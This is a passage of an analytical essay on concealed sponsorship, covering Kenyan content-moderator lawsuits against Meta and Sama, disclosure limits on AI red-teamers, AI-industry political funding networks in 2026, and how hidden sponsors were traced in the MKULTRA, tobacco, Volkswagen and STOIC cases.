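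A separate case shows that using a local contractor can make a foreign client easier to sue. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. Sama ran that centre and stopped the work three months after the filing, so Meta would have had a better argument if the petitioners had waited until the spring of 2023.

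The employment cases have moved slowly. Mediation failed in 2023, and Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of using it to buy time. The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decision (allAfrica, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, 2026). In April, allAfrica reported that the court had backed the moderators, but the only order in the article required a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The second group's case was back in court on 19 October, and its claims were still unproven (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026). Thirty former moderators have also sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

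### A bill on who answers for outsourced workers

Parliament may change the rules for later cases. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* quotes a draft clause that makes an outsourcing company responsible for any claim under its employees' contracts. The company could not defend itself by saying that somebody else had benefited from the work, which would help a worker whose employer points to an unnamed foreign client. The quoted wording does not expressly exempt the client from liability, but Meta could cite it as evidence that Parliament meant only the contractor to be liable.

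In December 2024, after Sama had approached him about its legal troubles, President William Ruto said of the change that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament at the time. Its sponsor, Senator Cheruiyot, said it would attract investment while respecting labour law, Kenyans.co.ke reported. Thirty-six digital workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, but in June 2026 the judge dismissed their petition as premature because a bill is not yet law, according to The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August, and in late September it was awaiting the president's assent.

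A client can also end a contract. Sama kept labelling data for Meta's AI after it stopped moderating content for the company. In March 2026 a Kenyan group, the Oversight Lab, asked the data protection regulator to investigate reports that Sama's annotators had seen bathroom visits, bank cards and other private scenes recorded by Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* (2026). The people recorded knew even less than the annotators about who was watching. In April, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs because Meta had ended a major contract, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

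Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of cutting ties to avoid accountability. The timing fits the accusation, but companies end contracts for many reasons, and ending this one does not release Meta from the lawsuits. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and provide trained support on site. Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health care. Ngugi's (2026) *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* reports that the Oversight Lab has since called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, arguing that workers now have to seek redress from a contractor instead of the company that benefits.

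During the layoffs, the pay research group WageIndicator and Kenya's Data Labelers Association ran an anonymous survey, which WageIndicator published as *Life After Meta* (2026). Fifty-seven people completed it. Six in ten found their work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. In the previous month, men had earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) from their main platform or employer, and women about 21,800. These averages are not adjusted for hours worked. The sample was small and voluntary, and the timing probably increased the share who were worried. The survey covered data workers in general, so it cannot show whether red-teamers are better or worse off.

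### Expert testers and the safe-harbour proposal

When an AI company directly hires an expert to attack an unreleased model, the expert knows the client, and the NDA matters mostly for publication. If it covers the findings, the company decides whether anyone else may read them and when, and a tester who believes a serious flaw remains must ask permission to say so or risk a claim for breach of contract. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed would help criminals, but a fixed delay is enough to prevent that. An NDA with no end date also lets the company suppress findings that are merely embarrassing.

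Researchers who test released models uninvited have usually signed no NDA, but they also lack permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Other researchers, unsure of the consequences, shared their findings only with close contacts or chose less sensitive problems to study. The evidence for this caution came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it does not show how common it was.

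Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed its vulnerability disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it would promise not to suspend accounts for such research. A company could keep ordinary misusers from claiming this protection by letting universities or nonprofits decide which researchers' accounts qualify, or by offering a transparent appeal after a suspension.

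The commitments would be voluntary, and a company that wrote strict disclosure rules would keep much of its control over timing. The proposal also covers only outside researchers working on models that the public can already use. The NDA would still bind an expert testing an unreleased model, and the platform's terms would still bind an Outlier freelancer. Protecting these workers would require an exception in those contracts for safety reports, and an address where they could send reports to the client without learning its name.

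## Advocacy groups and paid influencers funded by AI interests

Freelance data workers often do not know which company ordered their work. In paid political advocacy, the workers usually know who the client is, but the people they are trying to persuade do not. This was true of two American campaigns in 2026, one that asked charities for endorsements and one that paid social media influencers. A third group, which favours AI regulation, named its main corporate donor but kept others secret.

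### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI and Common Sense Media were opponents until the beginning of 2026. They had promoted rival California ballot measures on children's use of AI, and OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill that Common Sense co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. On 9 January they jointly announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media wrote. It would require companies to check users' ages, stop advertising to children and undergo annual independent safety audits.

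The day before, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a committee to promote the measure, according to Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company that summarised the San Francisco Standard's investigation on its blog. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state form that the company signed on 22 January, the committee's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The form also lists the sponsor, OpenAI OpCo, as 99% owned by OpenAI Global, whose members are Microsoft and OAI Corporation.

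Mysterium VPN reports that the coalition's emails to the child-safety groups in February, a month before its public debut, called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". Common Sense had written the measure, so the phrase was not false, but it would have led readers to think of an organisation with a history of fighting AI companies. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area told its viewers that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition. That wording makes it sound as though the coalition existed before OpenAI became involved.

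So a sponsor can appear in a public filing and still be hidden from the people its campaign approaches. To find the form, a charity would have had to suspect that the coalition was also a California political committee and then search the state's records. OpenAI's support for the ballot measure was well enough known that in March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organisations wrote to the company asking it to withdraw the measure, which they said limited families' ability to sue. But the coalition was asking for endorsements of policy proposals that closely resembled the measure, according to Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*. A group would have had to notice the resemblance to guess who was behind the request. The groups bear a little of the responsibility, because a charity ought to check who runs a campaign before endorsing it. But the coalition could have made the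 search unnecessary by using its full registered name.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to Gizmodo. It is unclear how much of this reached the coalition, though the Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. Gizmodo also noted, as a possible motive, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that provides age verification, which the measure would have required of AI firms. The groups could have weighed this, though nobody has shown that it influenced OpenAI's position.

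OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the coalition, and at least two organisations withdrew their support. The company later made the same kind of case under its own name. In a letter of 28 August, OpenAI (2026) told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that it strongly supported Senate Bill 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots. OpenAI also said in a public statement that the bill built on the company's work on the earlier measure.

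### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Leading the Future, a *super PAC* launched in August 2025, wants light national rules on AI in place of separate state laws. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but must name its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed the main donors in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and its owners, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

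By the spring of 2026, Leading the Future had reported no election advertising of its own. It gave money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republican candidates, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. It also gave money to Build American AI, a *non-disclosing nonprofit* that promotes the industry's views on policy. Such groups, usually called 501(c)(4)s in the United States after a section of the tax code, may do some political work and generally do not have to name their donors.

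| Payment | What the public could find out |
|---|---|
| Donors to Leading the Future | Names and amounts, from FEC filings |
| Leading the Future to American Mission and Think Big | $10 million each by April 2026, from FEC filings |
| American Mission and Think Big to two Delaware companies | The companies' names and the amounts, but not which firms did the work |
| Leading the Future to Build American AI | $500,000 by the end of 2025, from FEC filings |
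| Other donors to Build American AI | Neither names nor amounts |
| Build American AI, through an agency, to influencers | Nothing until a reporter described the offers |

Campaign Legal Center has a lot of circumstantial evidence for its argument that the two Delaware companies are shells that hide the real suppliers. Both registered on 30 October 2025 and give mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website or any known client outside Leading the Future's network. Yet the super PACs reported buying polling, television advertising, text messages and several kinds of consulting from them, a wider range of services than a new firm with one or two clients would normally offer.

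The two companies had received about $39 million by late October, according to figures from The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The FEC could not rule on the complaint because it had too few commissioners. If the allegation is right, this part of the network hides contractors while leaving the sponsors visible, so a voter can find out that the Brockmans helped pay for an attack advertisement but not which firm made it.

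When Build American AI launched in October 2025, someone familiar with its plans said it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The $500,000 from Leading the Future would have covered a twentieth of that. If the group kept to its plan, the rest came from later transfers or from donors it has not named.

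Some of the money went on recruiting supporters. Build American AI advertised its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found from Google and Meta data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar a name. People who sign up after seeing an advertisement may sincerely agree with it, but a legislator who hears "grassroots" will picture people who organised themselves.

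Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, previously ran the Digital First Project, which took public positions on technology policy but was not a legal entity. He told Transformer that it was a project of the nonprofit American Resolve. American Resolve was set up by a vice-president of Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy where Leamer was also a vice-president. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that over three-quarters of American Resolve's spending in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory. American Resolve's secretary is now Build American AI's president. These ties show that Build American AI's leaders have used this kind of arrangement before, but they do not show who funds the group.

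### Influencers who did not name the client

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying influencers to promote its views (*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*). Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

The campaign had two stages. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American AI. One, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. In the second, agencies offered about $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress as a threat. In a sample script, the speaker worries that China will get "personal data from me and my kids" and ends by declaring loyalty to "Team USA", according to the excerpts in Tech Oversight Project's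 *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. Its headline claim that OpenAI and Palantir funded the network goes further than the excerpts, and both companies deny it.

SM4 and the influencers knew who the client was. Build American AI had given influencers a briefing document, which said it wanted to reach beyond "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators to male influencers and political commentators. Viewers knew much less. Lorenz identified two early posts that the influencers had labelled as advertisements without naming the client. Viewers could tell from the label that someone had paid for the post, but if they were watching a parent talk about using AI to stay organised, they could easily have guessed that the client was a software company.

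Naming Build American AI would have corrected that guess and let viewers look the group up. But they would still have been unable to find out who funds it, as the journalists were.

### Company money and executives' money

Campaign Legal Center's figures for Leading the Future add up to about $125 million in contributions. Companies gave $50 million, nearly all of it from Andreessen Horowitz, and individuals gave $75 million, including $25 million from the Brockmans, a fifth of the total. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Palantir also denied funding them, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. Both denials are consistent with the FEC filings. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 to American Mission, but through what appears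 to be his own company.

The distinction between company and personal money matters because a company's directors and investors can demand an explanation for its spending, whereas Brockman answers only to himself for his own donation. But Leading the Future benefits from the companies' names either way. It says it has the support of executives from OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity, and a politician deciding whether to oppose it may not care whether the executives or their companies gave the money.

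On 1 June OpenAI published a fuller position, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". According to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, Transformer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had contributed ideas to the super PAC's creation. OpenAI replied that Lehane was not involved in its legal strategy, which does not answer whether he helped to plan the super PAC.

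In its June statement, OpenAI also said that it had made no donations to political candidates or campaigns. This is accurate only if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns, because OpenAI had financed the coalition's work for a ballot measure earlier that year. The company also asked advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing (making a paid campaign look spontaneous), a standard that the coalition's emails in February did not meet.

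Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to super PACs and non-disclosing nonprofits from AI developers, executives and investors. The total is a fair measure of the industry's political weight, but it combines companies' gifts with those of their staff, so it cannot show whether a particular company paid. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September. OpenAI says it gave nothing, so his withdrawal changed the network's finances but not the company's stated contribution.

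### Public First Action

Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards and is the main opponent of Leading the Future. It is also a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors, and it funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports both. The super PACs must name their donors, but for money that comes through Public First Action, they need only name Public First Action.

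On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to the group, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while AI policy was made. Many journalists assumed that the money would help candidates. The Spokesman-Review ran a Bloomberg report by Birnbaum under the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. But Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, a restriction that neither of them mentioned for about two months. The company disclosed it only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

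The public knew that Anthropic had donated to Public First Action but did not know the terms of the gift. Transformer argued that the silence about the terms probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors thought Anthropic's wealth was backing it in the elections. There is no evidence that either organisation planned this, but both could have corrected the coverage at any time.

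In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. In April its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections. The difference could matter because, on the day of the first gift, Public First Action had announced advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Nobody outside the group can tell which donor's money paid for them.

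Education can also be hard to distinguish from electioneering. One of the group's advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to phone him about AI safeguards. It did not tell them how to vote, so tax officials might not count it as political activity.

Even with a strict ban on using it for elections, Anthropic's $40 million gift can free other money for them. A nonprofit of this kind must not make election work its main activity, which usually means keeping it below half of its spending. The gift can pay for public education, and each dollar spent that way lets the group spend nearly another dollar from other donors on elections.

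Those other donors are mostly unknown. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by April, and none of that money could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift. At the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million had come from others. Some donors have given openly to the super PACs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). His donation should be counted separately from Anthropic's if the Brockmans' donations are counted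 separately from OpenAI's.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed, many of them in safe seats. The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him before he lost a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

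Leading the Future has been more open than Public First Action about who funds its candidate advertising. Its super PACs name the wealthy individuals and firms that fund them, though they are less open about the suppliers they pay. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its leading AI policy issue. Its largest corporate donor is publicly known, but many of the people whose money could actually go to elections are not.

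### The case for donor privacy

Public First Action has a general policy of not commenting on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard". The practice is common, but that alone does not justify it.

A stronger defence of anonymity is that people can be punished for their opinions when they are exposed. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats. Donors to AI campaigns face milder but real risks. While OpenAI was restructuring into a for-profit company, it subpoenaed leaders of advocacy groups that had opposed the change. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the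 home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, who called it "the most stressful period of my professional life", according to *The Influence Machine*. OpenAI described the subpoenas as routine, but a small donor who heard about them might still prefer to stay anonymous.

Employees have a further reason to donate anonymously. Two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, gave to Public First's super PACs under their own names, but their employer supports the same cause. Someone at a company that opposes regulation would take a greater risk by donating openly.

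This argument is much weaker for a corporation or a billionaire, who can afford lawyers and has more influence to account for. It is also weaker for money that ends up in election advertising, since the donor could have supported research or public education instead. A reasonable compromise would be to name donors above a high threshold and describe the rest in general terms, such as by publishing the share of income that comes from AI companies and their staff. Voters could then judge whose interests a group serves without learning the name of every donor.

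Donor privacy is no reason for a group to hide its own name from its audience. A lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers had published one of the Instagram posts with an advertising label but without naming the client. When The Insider looked at the post again after WIRED's report, she had added a line saying she was proud to work with Build American AI. This showed viewers who had hired her without identifying any donors.

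## How hidden sponsors have been identified

*Attribution* means establishing who was behind an act and stating the evidence and degree of confidence. Sometimes it is easy, as with the California filing that named OpenAI as the child-safety coalition's sponsor. In harder cases, investigators have relied on payment records, documents obtained through lawsuits, people with inside knowledge, and traces left by online accounts. A payment record can show where money came from but often not what it bought. Login data may identify the firm that ran an account but not the firm's client, because the client never logged in.

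### Payment records and the CIA's front foundations

From 1953 to 1964 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran MKULTRA, a secret research programme on drugs, hypnosis and other ways of controlling behaviour. At least six of its 149 subprojects tested substances on people without their knowledge. The CIA paid for much of the work through "cut-outs", intermediaries that hid the source of the money. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, identifies two of them as the Geschickter Fund for Medical Research, run by a Georgetown University professor, and the Human Ecology Society, run by a neurologist at Cornell's medical school.

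Much of what these front organisations did was ordinary. John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, told senators that the society was run "exactly like any other foundation". It checked that researchers spent their grants on the agreed purpose and let them publish whatever they found. One project studied refugees from the Hungarian uprising. Readers of such a study would have found no sign of the CIA in it, and most of the researchers did not know of the connection.

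In January 1973 the CIA destroyed what it believed were all the MKULTRA files. When Senate committees investigated two years later, their main source was a 1963 report by the agency's inspector general. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the transcript of a later hearing, seven boxes had survived because a budget section had sent them to a records centre in 1970 under its own name instead of the project's. The people who destroyed the files and those who searched for evidence in 1975 both missed them.

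Frank Laubinger, a CIA employee, found the boxes in March 1977 while answering Freedom of Information Act requests. He had checked every list of material that the responsible branch had put into storage. The boxes held about 8,000 pages, mostly vouchers, accounts and approvals for payments. These records allowed the agency to identify 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities.

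Payment records are good evidence because people keep them for accounting, even when the work is secret. The inspector general had noted that the CIA kept no records of how it planned and approved its drug tests, but somebody still had to account for the money. A record made at the time is also harder to explain away than a recollection. Philip Goldman, who had handled the money for a drug-testing operation in San Francisco, testified that he knew only about its receipts. Senator Edward Kennedy then showed him a 1963 memorandum, signed by Goldman, that assessed the experiments.

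The records showed much less about what the money had bought. In one case the CIA gave $375,000 to a hospital building fund through an intermediary, so that it looked like a private donation. The federal government then matched it, as it would have matched a genuine one. According to internal papers, the agency hoped to get a sixth of the space in the new wing, cover jobs for up to three of its biochemists, and patients for experiments in return. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, agreed that these were clearly the intentions but told the senators, "We do not know what was done there."

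The building was the Gorman Annex at Georgetown University Hospital. The National Security Archive writes that the CIA gained a "ready supply of patients and students" there. That fairly describes the plan, but the CIA told the Senate it could not tell from the surviving papers whether its later drug research at Georgetown had used the annex.

A search of payment records can also miss a payment that went through a second intermediary. Laubinger testified that the CIA had never funded a proposed study of how to cause concussion, but he corrected himself in September. He had been looking for payments with an MKULTRA project number, and the agency had paid for a year of earlier work on the subject through the US Navy, under an ordinary contract. The scientist who did that work learned of the CIA's role only later.

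False names cause a similar problem. George White, the federal narcotics agent who ran the San Francisco operation, appeared in the files as "Morgan Hall". The files also contained the names of two other apparent agents, and in August 1977 the CIA could not match either name to a real person. The files identified the agency as the sponsor but did not name any of the people it had drugged without their knowledge.

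### Who answered for MKULTRA

The National Security Archive describes the outcome of the CIA's drug-testing programme, for both institutions and individuals, as "near-total impunity". Sidney Gottlieb, who had run the programme, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 1977 under a grant of immunity from prosecution, according to HistoryNet's *Gottlieb Testifies On CIA Drug Program*. The US Justice Department did conclude that the CIA might have a legal duty to find and notify people whose health the tests could still be harming, according to the CIA's *Letter to Mr. O'Grady from (Deleted) re Your File No. L4730*, addressed to a lawyer for Val Orlikow, a former patient of the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron.

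Cameron subjected patients in Montreal to weeks of drug-induced sleep and to electroshock at up to 75 times the usual intensity. The CIA gave him $60,000 through a front organisation. In 1988 the Justice Department settled with nine of his patients for $750,000, an average of about $83,000 each (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

Other patients and their families are still suing in Quebec, but not the CIA, whose sponsorship was hidden from them. Canadian courts dismissed the claim against the United States because foreign states are immune from such suits, according to *Canada Letter* (2024). The Canadian Press' *MK-ULTRA mind control class action authorized by Quebec Superior Court* (2025) reported that on 31 July 2025 the court allowed a class action to proceed against the Royal Victoria Hospital, McGill University and the Canadian government. The hospital tried to appeal and failed.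 Earlier patients had lost similar cases, but according to Canadian Lawyer's *Hôpital Royal Victoria v. Tanny*, the appeal judge distinguished them because they concerned one doctor's treatment, whereas this one alleges a system of experiments that the institutions ran and the government helped to fund. The three defendants now have to defend themselves, but these rulings do not establish that they are liable.

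Many of the intermediaries have never been publicly identified. In August 1977 a lawyer and a doctor from the consumer group Public Citizen asked the CIA for the names of everyone who had done MKULTRA research. The agency released the contracts and the names of 59 institutions that had agreed to be named, but withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the individual researchers. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), ruling that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whose names the law allowed the CIA director to protect even if they would have done the same work without a promise of secrecy. The director could also withhold an institution's name if a knowledgeable observer might use it to identify the researcher.

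Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the definition far too broad. He would have protected only sources who had an express or implied promise of confidentiality. He also pointed out that the CIA could have relied on a separate exemption for classified material, which the courts can review. Paul Levy, who argued the case for the requesters, said the ruling almost completely exempted the CIA from the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Give CIA Sweeping Secrecy Powers*.

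Turner had a decent argument for not publishing the names, since exposure could damage the reputations of people who had never knowingly worked for the CIA. That argument did not justify keeping the facts from the researchers themselves. Kennedy urged the agency in 1977 to tell them privately. The agency notified the 80 institutions, but the court noted that the agency had evidently made no similar effort to contact the 185 individuals.

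### Documents from lawsuits and the tobacco companies

In January 1954 American cigarette companies announced that they would pay for independent research into smoking and health. The body they created later became the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies signed the announcement, so the funding was public, but outsiders could not see how much of the research the companies and their lawyers controlled. A board of scientists reviewed the council's ordinary grants, but lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects", some of which produced witnesses for the industry.

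Lawsuits by smokers revealed part of this story. More emerged in 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received several thousand pages that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had copied from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The US government sued the industry in 1999, and *discovery* took about four years. In this stage of an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. After a nine-month trial, the judge relied on 84 live witnesses, written testimony from 162 and 14,000 documents, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009).

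In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler held the manufacturers, the council and the Tobacco Institute (the industry's lobbying body) liable for a decades-long scheme to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She ruled under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organised crime that the government can also enforce through civil suits. Separate parts of her judgment cover how the companies picked the council's scientific advisers, the council's special projects, and the special accounts from which lawyers paid for further research.

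The appeals court upheld most of this. Three of the rules applied in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009) make it harder for a sponsor to use a front as a shield:

- In mail fraud, the intent that matters belongs to the person who caused the mailing. It does not matter who wrote or posted it.
- A court can infer a conspiracy from close relationships together with other circumstantial evidence, so the government does not need a written agreement to deceive.
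- A half-truth can be fraud if its author means it to create a false belief and to profit from the result.

Not every concealed sponsorship is fraud under these rules. The cigarette companies misled customers about a product they sold, and their own research contradicted their public statements. A company that secretly funds a campaign of sincere arguments may deceive people about who is speaking, but a RICO claim would require a scheme to defraud and a pattern of such acts.

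The appeals court dismissed the two front bodies from the case because they had already dissolved under an earlier settlement and it saw no point in forbidding them to do anything. The sponsors were held liable and the intermediaries were gone, the reverse of the outcome in Montreal. But the sponsors did not lose much money. The courts refused to make them give up past profits or pay for programmes to help smokers quit, because RICO allows this kind of remedy only to prevent future violations. The sponsors did have to publish corrections, which appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to *10 appalling tobacco facts*.

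Evidence from a trial deserves more confidence than most other evidence about sponsors. The documents come from the sponsor's own files, its lawyers can challenge how the other side reads them, and a judge has to give reasons. A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, but 14,000 documents leave less room for doubt than that standard suggests. However, somebody must first know enough to sue, which is the main weakness of relying on trials. The claimant also needs money and years to pursue the case, and a settlement can end it before the documents become public. Sponsors can make discovery harder by routing sensitive work through lawyers, as the tobacco companies did, and then claiming that the papers are confidential legal advice.

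### Insiders, journalists and the carmakers' monkey tests

Journalists can use lawsuit documents long before a judge rules on them. In January 2018, Jack Ewing of the New York Times used records from litigation against Volkswagen to describe a 2014 experiment at the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in New Mexico. The laboratory had put ten monkeys in sealed chambers, where they breathed diluted exhaust from a recent diesel Volkswagen Beetle or an older Ford pickup. The experiment was meant to show that modern diesel engines were cleaner.

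The laboratory's client was EUGT, a German research association on transport and health. Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch had founded it in 2007, and by the time of the experiment the three carmakers were funding it. EUGT commissioned research but did none itself. Its backers were publicly known, so anyone who had heard of the monkey tests could have found out who was paying. The public had not heard of them, because the laboratory never published the study, and EUGT closed in 2017.

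A contractor that knows who the sponsor is can still be deceived about the work. Lovelace knew its client and knew that Volkswagen was involved, but its scientists did not know that Volkswagen had fitted the Beetle with software that reduced its emissions when it detected test conditions. The comparison was therefore rigged before the tests on monkeys began.

After the report, all three carmakers condemned the experiment, and Volkswagen suspended its head of external relations, Thomas Steg. The consequences came faster than in the tobacco case, but the companies themselves decided which of their staff to discipline and how far up the hierarchy to go.

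People with inside knowledge can explain what a payment was for, which a voucher rarely shows, but they usually know only their own part of the chain. The influencers SM4 hired, for example, could name Build American AI but not its donors. Insiders may also be wrong or have a stake in the story, so a disputed claim, such as Nathan Leamer's about OpenAI's funding, still needs a bank record or contract to support it.

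### Technical traces and firms that sell influence

A social media company that suspects a group of accounts of posing as unconnected citizens can check data that its users cannot see, such as whether the accounts log in from the same internet address or device, share a phone number or payment card, or keep the same working hours. Any one of these matches can have an innocent explanation, since hundreds of people may use one office network, but several together are much harder to explain. If someone has also used one of the devices to log in to the real account of a marketing firm employee, investigators have a lead to the operator.

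In May 2024 Meta and OpenAI both linked a network of fake accounts to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts, many of which had posed as Jewish students, African Americans or other concerned citizens while commenting on the war in Gaza. OpenAI found that people in Israel had used its models to write comments and articles for the operation and to invent biographies for fake users. Meta could see how the accounts behaved and OpenAI could see the material being written, so their agreement is better evidence than either finding alone. However, neither company published enough data for outsiders to repeat its analysis.

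Neither Meta nor OpenAI named STOIC's client. They did not have records of the contract or the payment, and the client had no need to use the accounts itself. The subject of the posts was weak evidence of the client's identity, because many governments, charities and private donors could have wanted to defend Israel's conduct of the war. OpenAI also found the operation commenting on India's election, which suggests that STOIC either had a second client or was testing its methods.

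A week later the New York Times, citing documents and current and former officials, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and budgeted about $2 million for it. The ministry denied involvement. A reader could reasonably be more confident of the campaign's link to STOIC than of its link to the ministry, because the STOIC link rests on two companies' internal data.

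Investigators sometimes identify a contractor without identifying its client. In 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events that it connected to the Israeli firm Archimedes Group, which had targeted elections and politics mainly in Africa. The network had spent about $812,000 on advertisements, paid for in Brazilian reais, Israeli shekels and US dollars. Facebook banned the firm but did not say who had hired it. The firm's clients may have paid it in different currencies from those it used to buy the advertisements.

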